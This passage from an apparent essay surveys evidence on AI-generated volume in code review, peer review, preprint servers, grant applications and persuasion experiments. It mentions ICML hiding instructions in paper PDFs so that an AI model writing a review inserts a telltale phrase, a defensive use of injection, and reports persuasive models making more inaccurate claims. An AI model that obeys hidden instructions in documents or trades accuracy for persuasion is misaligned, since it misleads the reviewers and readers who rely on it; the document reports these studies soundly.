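| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
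| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed and commented on more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Many of the human reviews were approvals with no comment.

The share of the company's code changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Someone also has to notice a mistake before undoing it, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

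The company had advantages that curl lacks. It paid for both writing and reviewing, so it could slow the writing or spend more on reviewing. Its reviewers knew the authors and could ask them to fix their own mistakes, while curl's team deals with strangers who may never return. The researchers chose an unusually favourable case, a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and they think its gains are closer to an upper limit than an industry average.

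Open-source AI projects also do less human review where they use more automation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the study weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

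## Peer review and preprints

Scientists also rely on peer review to check new work before others build on it. A journal or conference sends each paper to a few experts, who point out weaknesses and recommend whether to publish it. Other researchers can't check thousands of papers, so they mostly read the ones that passed. Peer review therefore allocates the limited attention of both reviewers and readers.

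Researchers usually review papers unpaid, so their spare time limits how many papers a field can check. This was manageable for a long time because, contrary to Brandolini's law, a paper took months to produce and only hours to review. AI shortens the time it takes to produce a paper but doesn't give reviewers more time to check it.

AI also makes it worthwhile to submit weak papers in bulk, because acceptance depends partly on luck. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment at a large AI conference in which decisions depended heavily on which reviewers a paper got. Suppose a weak paper has a one in ten chance of being accepted. An author who submits ten of them has about a 65% chance of at least one acceptance, and at four reviews per paper, other people have to write 40 reviews.

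### AI-written papers and reviews at ICLR 2026

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, makes its submissions and reviews public, so outsiders can study them. For the 2026 conference, ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. If each review took four hours, the reviewing would have taken more than 300,000 hours. The conference accepted 5,355 of the submissions, or 27.4%.

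Authors reply to their reviews before the conference decides, so a reviewer with a chatbot can also create work for authors. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports one author's complaint that a reviewer had asked 40 AI-generated questions. AI-written questions are often generic. When Baumann and colleagues had the AI model Claude review a sample of ICLR papers, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of them. A question like that takes seconds to generate for any paper, but the authors may need a new experiment to answer it.

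Emi's company, Pangram, whose detector Wiki Education uses, ran a newer program called EditLens on the conference's reviews. EditLens sorts each review into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classed 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. For the papers, Pangram used another program that splits a text into segments and counts how many look AI-written. In 9% of the papers, more than half the text looked AI-written, and TechStory reports that 199 papers, about 1%, were fully AI-generated.

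To measure the error rate, Pangram also ran EditLens on ICLR reviews from 2022. The detector classed none of the human-written reviews as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited with AI. Pangram was testing its own product, but the larger problem is that the 2022 reviews contain hardly any text polished with a chatbot. The test therefore can't measure how often EditLens mistakes a polished human review for one that AI wrote from scratch. The difference matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar.

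Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026), in *Sem-Detect*, built a detector for AI-generated peer reviews that looks at a review's arguments as well as its wording. It compares each review, claim by claim, with three AI-generated reviews of the same paper. AI models tend to raise the same points as each other, while people raise more points that no other reviewer does. In tests with a limit of one false alarm per 1,000 reviews, Sem-Detect caught 76% of fully AI-generated reviews, while another detector, EditLens, caught 61%.

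Pangram's figure of 21% could therefore be too low, because EditLens misses some AI-generated reviews. It could also be too high because, as Duarte and colleagues point out, EditLens may give similar scores to an AI-generated review and a human one that AI has thoroughly polished. Either way, the share has been growing. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) applied a third detector to ICLR reviews from 2022 to 2025 and found a higher share every year.

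AI-written reviews gave higher scores than human ones, and papers with more AI-written text got lower scores. Baumann and colleagues then tested how well the scores predicted decisions, using 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, as labeled by Pangram. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the better human score about 82% of the time and the better AI score about 71% of the time. Part of this gap may come from averaging, because most of these papers had more human reviews than AI ones. The people making the decisions may also have discounted reviews they suspected were AI-written.

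ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee batches of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could decide that a flagged review was still useful. ICLR removed reviewers from the pool if they repeatedly wrote poor reviews, whether or not they had used AI. This approach limits the harm from a false alarm, but it gives area chairs more work.

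The organisers checked papers for references to publications that don't exist. Software extracted each paper's references and searched for them in databases and on the web, but it often flagged real ones, such as foreign papers whose titles the authors had translated. An area chair checked each flagged reference, and the programme chairs checked it again. At least three people looked at every flagged paper. If even one reference was confirmed as invented, the organisers desk-rejected the paper, meaning they rejected it without relying on the reviewers' verdict. Nobody had to refute the rest of the paper, as with Wikipedia's speedy deletions.

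### Rules at later conferences

Leading AI conferences in 2026 disagreed on which uses of AI to allow. The table draws on the comparison in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) and on the conferences' own statements. ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS are both large machine-learning conferences.

| Conference | Authors | Reviewers |
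|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | May use AI but must declare any use | May use AI for language but must declare it |
| ICML 2026 | May use AI for writing and research | Either no AI, or AI only to understand papers and polish reviews |
| NeurIPS 2026, main programme | Need not declare AI editing | May use only a tool the conference approves, on papers where it is allowed |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | May use AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes | May not use AI to write reviews |

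In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using AI. In 2026, it let authors choose which of the two policies would apply to their reviewers. To catch violations of the strict policy, it hid instructions in the PDFs it sent out that could lead an AI system to put a telltale phrase in the review. ICML flagged about 1% of all reviews this way and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, as a penalty. ICML did enforce the policy against some reviewers, so Baumann and colleagues go too far in calling it impossible to enforce, but a reviewer who noticed the phrase could delete it.

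NeurIPS was strictest about position papers, which argue for a view instead of mainly reporting new results. The track's organisers required people to write these papers themselves because submitting AI-generated text "externalises the cost of verifying that work, imposing it on reviewers" (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram's detector nevertheless flagged every segment of 273 of the 969 submissions (28.2%). In the datasets and evaluations track, it flagged every segment of 2.1% of a sample of papers. Authors in that track may write the text with AI, but they also need a dataset or test results, which a position paper doesn't require.

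The organisers tested the detector before acting on its results. They took ten passages from papers published before ChatGPT and had a language model edit, rewrite or replace them in 12 different ways. The detector flagged none of the versions that the rules allowed, and it flagged the kinds that clearly broke them, but ten passages are a small sample. The organisers also switched to shorter segments of about 100 words, so that a few AI-written sentences couldn't make a whole page look AI-written. With this change, the share of papers with at least 90% of their segments flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

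They rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal. These included 22 with lower scores whose authors had denied using AI or not declared it. For another 123, authors had to prove they had followed the rules by supplying an online version history showing their own draft, the AI-edited text and their later corrections. Authors already know how they wrote a paper, so documenting this takes them less work than it would take a reviewer to find out. But somebody still has to read the histories, and honest authors who didn't keep early drafts have little evidence to offer.

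Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia think detectors test for the wrong thing. Most conferences' rules allow a reviewer to write an assessment and ask a chatbot to correct the English. They forbid pasting a confidential paper into a public chatbot, even if the reviewer writes every word of the review. Yet a detector would rate the chatbot-corrected review as more likely to be AI-written.

They also warn that where few people break a rule, even a good detector can accuse more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 reviews break the rule, and a detector catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other reviews. It will correctly flag eight reviews and wrongly flag about ten. If 200 reviews broke the rule, it would correctly flag 160 and wrongly flag eight. The warning therefore applies less to the NeurIPS position papers, where violations were evidently common.

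*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI, another AI conference, gave every paper in its main track one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones.

### More papers and less informative prose

The best evidence on how AI affects researchers' output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The study covers 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review. They date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from three servers: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

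To identify AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies in the two versions. They then looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They counted authors as AI users from their first flagged paper. They compared these authors' output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers. AI use was associated with an increase in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN.

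These figures may overstate AI's effect. An author in a productive spell posts more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one, so some of the increase may have come before the AI use. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to show causation. Their data ends in mid-2024, before today's much stronger models.

The researchers also asked whether complex writing still indicates a good paper. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024. More complex papers were more likely to have been published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for field and month of posting.

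The results were similar for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, where the researchers measured quality by reviewers' scores. Publication and scores are both imperfect measures, since reviewers who suspect AI use may mark a paper down for it. But a busy editor who still uses sophisticated prose as a rough guide to which papers deserve attention would often choose the wrong ones.

### Letters to the editor

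The letters page of a medical journal is the part of scientific publishing closest to a debate. Readers write short criticisms of recent papers, and journals expect the authors to answer each letter they publish. An unanswered letter stays on the record, and readers may assume the authors had no answer. A language model can write a plausible criticism of almost any paper, while the authors have to check the criticism's claims against their data and the literature.

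Carlos Chaccour, a physician and researcher, began investigating such letters after receiving one about his own work. According to McGill University, the letter cited another of Chaccour's papers for a claim that paper did not make. The letter's author, who had never published one before, published 84 on 58 topics in 2025. Another author published 234 letters in 2024 and none the year before. If the criticised authors took three hours to check and answer each of those letters (an illustrative figure), one person would have created about 700 hours of work for others in a year.

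*Robot pen pals*, by Chaccour, Arrondo and colleagues, analysed more than 730,000 letters published since 2005 and found abnormal growth from 2023 to 2025. Much of the growth came from a small group whose combined output had been in the bottom 5% until 2022 and then rose to the top 5%. This group made up about 3% of active letter writers but wrote 22% of the letters. Its additional letters largely displaced those of other writers, because journals print a limited number.

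The researchers attribute the growth to AI, mainly because of its timing and size. They are probably right, since few people could write 234 informed letters in a year without help, but the study doesn't prove that AI wrote any particular letter. It also counts only published letters, so editors probably received many more. The letter writers may be hoping to add to their publication lists. In a medical journal editorial, Heidelbaugh, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that databases index letters along with other publications, and describe how someone could produce letters in bulk by searching for new papers and having AI criticise each one.

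Journal editors can refuse letters freely, which gives authors some protection. But an editor who publishes a poor letter leaves most of the work of dealing with it to the original paper's authors.

### Limits on arXiv submissions

Preprint servers do much less checking than journals. On arXiv, volunteer moderators check only that a paper is scholarly, of interest to researchers and in the right category. This takes far less time than a review, but they must do it for every paper. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions nearly doubled in the last two years, which is more than AI use would explain even if every author had started using it and increased their output by the 36% that Kusumegi and colleagues found. Better AI tools, new authors and the growth of research may account for the rest.

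arXiv first restricted the papers that are easiest to write with AI. Since October 2025, its computer science section has accepted review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Formally this was not a new rule, The Decoder reports, because such papers had never been an official content type and moderators had let them in at their discretion. The rule saves moderators' time by leaving the checking to peer reviewers, who have little time to spare either.

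Another preprint server, SocArXiv, went further and turned away most papers about AI for roughly three months starting in November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give the server time to write a policy.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop, according to Gault (2026). On 1 October it limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three awaiting a decision at once. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators.

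In October, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was a record and 4.4% more than in September. Both months had 22 weekdays, so the increase did not come from extra working days. Submissions had grown by just under 3% a month on average over the previous two years, and at that rate October's total would have been about 41,500. The author cap did not visibly slow the growth, but one month is too short to judge the policy.

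A cap on how many papers each person can submit per month may not reduce the total, because it only affects people who exceed it. Suppose 30,000 people submit one paper in a month, 3,000 submit two and 1,000 submit four, for a total of 40,000. A cap of two would remove at most 2,000 papers, or 5%. At arXiv's recent growth rate, other submissions would replace them in less than two months.

Prolific authors can also get around the cap. It counts papers in all subjects, including rejected ones, but not papers that a co-author submits, as the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) points out. Five co-authors can therefore submit ten papers a month between them. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. An author working alone can hold a third paper until the following month and still submit 24 a year.

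The cap could still achieve its main purpose, which is to share moderators' time more fairly. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors submitted many poor papers and took up a disproportionate share of that time. Good papers sometimes waited days or weeks as a result. If the cap stops even a few hundred people from sending ten poor papers a month, moderators could have less work even as total submissions keep rising. arXiv would need to publish waiting times or moderators' hours to show whether this is happening.

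### A limit on grant applications

A year earlier, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, introduced a similar cap on grant applications, which scientists review. NIH explained in the Federal Register (2025) that some researchers were submitting large numbers of applications, some of which may have been written with AI. It cited evidence that AI tools had enabled individual researchers to submit more than 40 applications each.

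Since late September 2025, NIH has accepted at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions* lists exceptions for training and conference grants. If several researchers lead a project together, the application counts towards each researcher's limit. NIH also won't consider applications that AI has substantially developed.

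NIH says that relatively few applicants had averaged more than six applications a year, so the limit may do little to reduce the total, as on arXiv. It does prevent anyone from sending reviewers 40 applications at once, but it also stops a productive researcher from submitting a seventh good one, whether or not AI helped write it.

### Whether AI help removes a language barrier

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI gives everyone the writing help that rich people always had, and their argument applies strongly to science. Researchers publish most important work in English, and those who grew up speaking another language spend longer on every paper. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. For authors with European-looking names at institutions in English-speaking countries,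 the increases ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. Names are a rough guide to first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI removed a language barrier.

Clearer English can help reviewers too, since they spend less time working out what an author means. But Kusumegi and colleagues measured how many papers people posted, not whether authors were treated fairly. An author who used to spend a month correcting English may now spend it on more research, or may split one study into three thin papers, and both count as higher output. The researchers also warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose may rely more on famous names and institutions, which would again disadvantage many of the authors who gained from AI writing help.

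Rules that target AI-written text are hardest on these authors because detectors have wrongly flagged non-native writers. Newer detectors are more accurate, but in tests even Sem-Detect mistook up to 3.5% of AI-polished human reviews for fully AI-generated ones. At that rate, up to 350 of every 10,000 reviewers who used AI only to correct their English could be falsely accused. Limits on the number of submissions avoid this problem, since an author who sends arXiv one paper a month can still use as much AI help with the English as the paper needs.

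## Experiments on whether more claims persuade more people

An author who has to answer a reviewer's 40 AI-generated questions loses time even if none of the questions is convincing. Voters and customers don't have to answer anything, so receiving many arguments affects them mainly if it changes their minds. Long before language models existed, psychologists tested whether longer lists of arguments are more persuasive. They found that the effect depends on how closely people read and how good the arguments are.

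### Nine arguments or three

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo asked undergraduates to read an editorial that recommended a comprehensive exam at their university. Each version gave either three or nine arguments, and the arguments were either strong or weak. *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) quotes examples of both kinds. One strong argument was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exam. One weak argument was that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

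Petty and Cacioppo also varied how much the students had at stake. Some read that the exams would start the next year, and others that they would start in ten years, after these students had left. The table shows the results as Catapano summarises them in *15 reasons you should read this article!*.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Exams start next year | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded less than three |
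| Exams start in ten years | Nine persuaded more than three | Nine persuaded more than three |

Students with something at stake read carefully, so more bad arguments gave them more reasons to reject the proposal. The others seem to have judged the case by its length. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) gives a possible explanation. If strong cases have usually come with longer and more detailed arguments, people may learn a rule that "length implies strength". The rule saves effort, but it was more reliable when a person had to think of all nine arguments.

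Other experiments only partly match the table. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that six arguments changed people's opinions more than two did when people expected to discuss the topic later. That fits the top left cell if her arguments were good. But *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared three and nine arguments of moderate quality and found that the number had no significant effect overall.

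Readers may also become suspicious of someone who argues too much. Catapano and two colleagues showed 969 people between one and ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. People who read ten reviews thought the reviewer was more expert, but also more biased, than people who read one did. The two impressions cancelled out, and ten reviews made the restaurant no more attractive than one. On average, participants said about three reviews from one person would seem like too many.

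That suspicion depends on readers seeing that all the reviews come from one person. Someone who uses AI to write ten reviews can put a different name on each, so readers have no obvious reason to suspect a single enthusiast. This may be part of the appeal of sending an agency thousands of letters under thousands of names instead of one long letter.

### When weak arguments dilute strong ones

Adding weaker arguments to a good case can make it less convincing. Weaver and colleagues took real public campaigns that listed ten reasons to do something and compared them with shorter versions containing only the strongest reasons. In one experiment, 34 smokers rated how inclined they were to quit on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw only the two most serious health risks averaged 5.36, while those who also saw eight lesser reasons, such as better-smelling clothes, averaged 3.90. In another, 107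 students were more likely to say they would vote after reading three reasons than after reading ten.

Weaver and colleagues think that readers average the strengths of the reasons in a list, while the people who write the list add them together. When the researchers asked 34 other people to choose an anti-smoking campaign, 88% picked the longer list. The samples were small, and only about 7% of the students invited to the voting study replied.

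Obermaier and Koch, in *The paradox of argument strength*, found that the effect of adding arguments depends on how weak they are. They asked 123 young adults to read a post recommending an annual health check and rate the idea out of 5. When the post gave only one strong argument, that a check can detect heart disease early, the average rating was 3.56. Adding three very weak arguments, including a free video about cholesterol, lowered it to 3.11. Adding three moderately good arguments, including savings for the health system, raised it to 4.07.

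These readers had little at stake, because Obermaier and Koch chose unfamiliar topics. The weak additions made the list less persuasive to them, although Petty and Cacioppo's results suggest that a longer list should impress such readers. The dilution effect isn't fully reliable either. *When Less is More* tested it on several subjects, including arguments about AI regulation, and found some sign of it in a first study but failed to replicate it in a second.

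If weak arguments dilute strong ones, filling a petition with everything a chatbot suggests is a mistake. But a campaigner can easily avoid it by asking for 50 arguments and using the best ten. The chatbot then helps by giving the campaigner more arguments to choose from.

### Political conversations with 77,000 people

The early experiments used printed text of fixed length, while a chatbot can keep producing claims as long as someone keeps talking to it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The 707 statements covered subjects such as health care, immigration and tax, and were balanced between left-wing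 and right-wing positions. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and seven exchanges. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' opinions after the chat with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The models received one of eight sets of instructions. Some were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or listen before arguing. The most effective was to present a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to moral values and listening first both did worse than the simple instruction.

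The researchers then used AI to count the factual claims in more than 91,000 conversations and fact-check all 466,769 of them. In the samples they compared, the AI's results closely matched the judgements of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had prepared for public use.

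Other factors people worry about mattered less. Telling the model about the participant's opinions or background added 0.4 points. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates for each reply. This added 2.3 points for two freely available models and also increased the number of claims they made.

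The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. The checking system rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but the share fell when the researchers told the most persuasive models to focus on facts.

| Share of claims rated accurate | Told to use facts | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

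The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations using these combinations contained 22 claims on average, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Across the whole study, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, and 16% were inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one. At the 20 minutes per claim assumed earlier, a person would need more than seven hours to check all 22.

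False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of well-established ones and starts using doubtful ones.

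The study leaves some doubt about whether the number of claims caused the persuasion. The researchers assigned instructions at random but did not directly control how many claims a model made. An instruction to use facts may also make a model write longer responses or sound more knowledgeable, and either could persuade people.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing volume itself. It compared newer models with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

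The AI's replies also averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI's replies to about the debaters' length and speed. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Its measured persuasiveness matched that of debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it had beaten them, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

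Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. Participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong.

This is good evidence that volume helps, but the slower AI also wrote fewer words and gave people more time to think. The debaters' results suggest that persuasion doesn't depend only on the number of claims. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five, but they did not become significantly more persuasive. They still did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12 claims, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive on average.

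The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A conversation shortly before a vote could therefore matter much more than the same conversation a year earlier.

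The last of the 2026 experiments measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect when participants decided again roughly four and a half months later.

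More facts may not always lead to more action. The researchers cite earlier work in which information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act politically. In the charity experiment, they told the AI to focus on what a donation would achieve, so the AI's success doesn't show that a long list of general facts would have raised as much money.

### How a persuasive chatbot resembles a Gish gallop

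At full speed, the AI made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or more than two a minute, which is too fast for anyone to check. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of true claims did. Eugenie Scott's creationist opponents had the same two advantages.

But Scott's audiences had to sit and listen, while participants in these experiments could ask questions, object or stop after two exchanges. They could interrupt the chatbot in the way that helped Scott on radio, and a participant who doubted one claim could have spent the whole conversation on it.

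Scott, however, knew her subject, while most participants were not experts on the policy in question. The AI could also answer an objection with another 300 words containing more claims. Knowledge offered some protection. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. Some of that gain may come from length, because the conversation contained more text than the message. Most of the AI-written text that agencies and courts receive is closer to the message, because officials can't question it as they read.

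The experiments also didn't have anyone argue against the AI in front of the participants, although a Gish gallop is meant to defeat an opponent. We therefore don't know how much of the AI's effect would remain if someone rebutted five of its 37 claims, or whether people would keep thinking about the other 32.

### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) matched 900 Americans with either another person or GPT-4 for a short structured debate. Some opponents also received personal information about the participant, such as age, sex and political affiliation. The topics varied in how strongly people tended to feel about them, which made 12 conditions in all. Participants said how much they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

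When GPT-4 had personal information about participants, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. News reports often leave out that ties were excluded. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human, though the margin of error is wide, from 26% to 161%.

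Salvi and colleagues' main result depends on personal information, but Hackenburg and colleagues found in their 2025 study that such information adds very little. Their study had far more participants, so it is better evidence on that point. Salvi and colleagues' debate experiment is weaker evidence about volume, because both sides argued in a fixed format. It does show that an AI can out-argue ordinary people even when the length of its arguments is limited.

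### The undisclosed test on Reddit

Participants in the AI experiments described so far had agreed to take part. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to know how well AI arguments would persuade people who had not agreed to take part. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters can award a symbol called a delta to a reply that changes their view.

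According to The Decoder, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. Some comments drew only on the original post. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. A third group came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* says a draft of the results reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

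There are three reasons to be cautious about that ratio. People who post on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, so they are probably easier to persuade than most. Human comments there include quick remarks that weren't written to win a delta, whereas every AI comment was an attempt to persuade. And at roughly 15 comments a day, the experiment tested the quality of the arguments rather than the effect of posting them in large numbers.

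The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They complained to the university and said they would have refused permission. The posters had not consented to being studied, or to having a model guess personal details about them. According to iAfrica, the researchers falsely told the AI that users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and a researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it wasn't harmful, but neither safeguard could replace the consent of the people they were trying to influence.

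The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was contacting the university.

The draft also reports that no user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. The community forbids AI-written comments, and its members read arguments closely enough to reward the good ones.

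### The objection that nobody is reading

The strong results above come from people who read what the AI wrote. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study the news media and misinformation, think people who fear mass persuasion overlook this. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they argue that people have overestimated AI's influence on elections. The large effects that many predicted for 2024 did not happen, and traditional sources of influence mattered more. Producing more messages doesn't give anyone more time to read them, and people already see only a tiny part of what is available.

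The effect of writing more posts depends on how a social network chooses which ones to show. Suppose a person reads 20 posts a day out of 1,000 that the network could show, and a campaign wrote 100 of the 1,000. If the network chose at random, the person would see two of the campaign's posts on average. If the campaign used AI to write 900 more, the person would see between ten and eleven. But networks don't choose at random, and if they favour friends and popular accounts, 900 extra posts from accounts that nobody follows may change nothing.

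Even messages that reach people usually have little effect. An essay in Government Technology points out that parties spend enormous sums on persuasion for very small effects, and that many other things influence elections. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that messages differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that it is hard to get someone to have a 14-minute political conversation without paying them.

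Simon and Altay's evidence comes mostly from the 2024 elections, and people have since become more used to talking to AI. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election is already paying attention, so the company that controls the chatbot doesn't have to attract them the way a campaign posting to strangers does. A voter can still ignore a campaign's text message, no matter how long the AI could keep the conversation going.

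The objection works well for social media, political advertising and newspaper letters pages, where readers or editors can ignore most of what arrives. It doesn't apply to people who also have limited attention but can't ignore what they receive, such as a tax official who has to consider every unique comment, a German judge with a 300-page application or a curl maintainer with a report of a security hole.

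Limited attention can even make volume more effective when people count messages without reading them. A board member who sees 20,000 emails against a rule and reads five is in much the same position as Petty and Cacioppo's students who would never have to take the exam, because the number is easier to take in than the arguments. Relying on the number isn't necessarily a mental shortcut, since a politician who cares about re-election has a good reason to care how many voters object. But it is a mistake when the emails don't come from the people named as their senders.

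None of these experiments used officials, judges or expert reviewers as readers. Petty and Cacioppo's results suggest that careful readers would give a long list of bad arguments less credit than a short one, and EPA's limited response to mass campaigns is consistent with that. But an official who is tired after reading 300 comments may read more like the students with nothing at stake. An experiment could test this by giving officials the same ten arguments at the start and at the end of a long day's reading.

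## Using AI to answer and to read arguments

An official who has read 300 comments and has thousands left can ask a language model to read the rest. People who answer arguments can use the same models as the people who send them, so answering an argument may only temporarily take more work than producing one. Some evidence already exists from people using AI to argue with believers in conspiracy theories, correct posts on a social network, review scientific papers and sort public comments.

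### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons and then discussed it with an AI model that argued against it. The discussions reduced belief by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs usually had modest effects, especially on committed believers.

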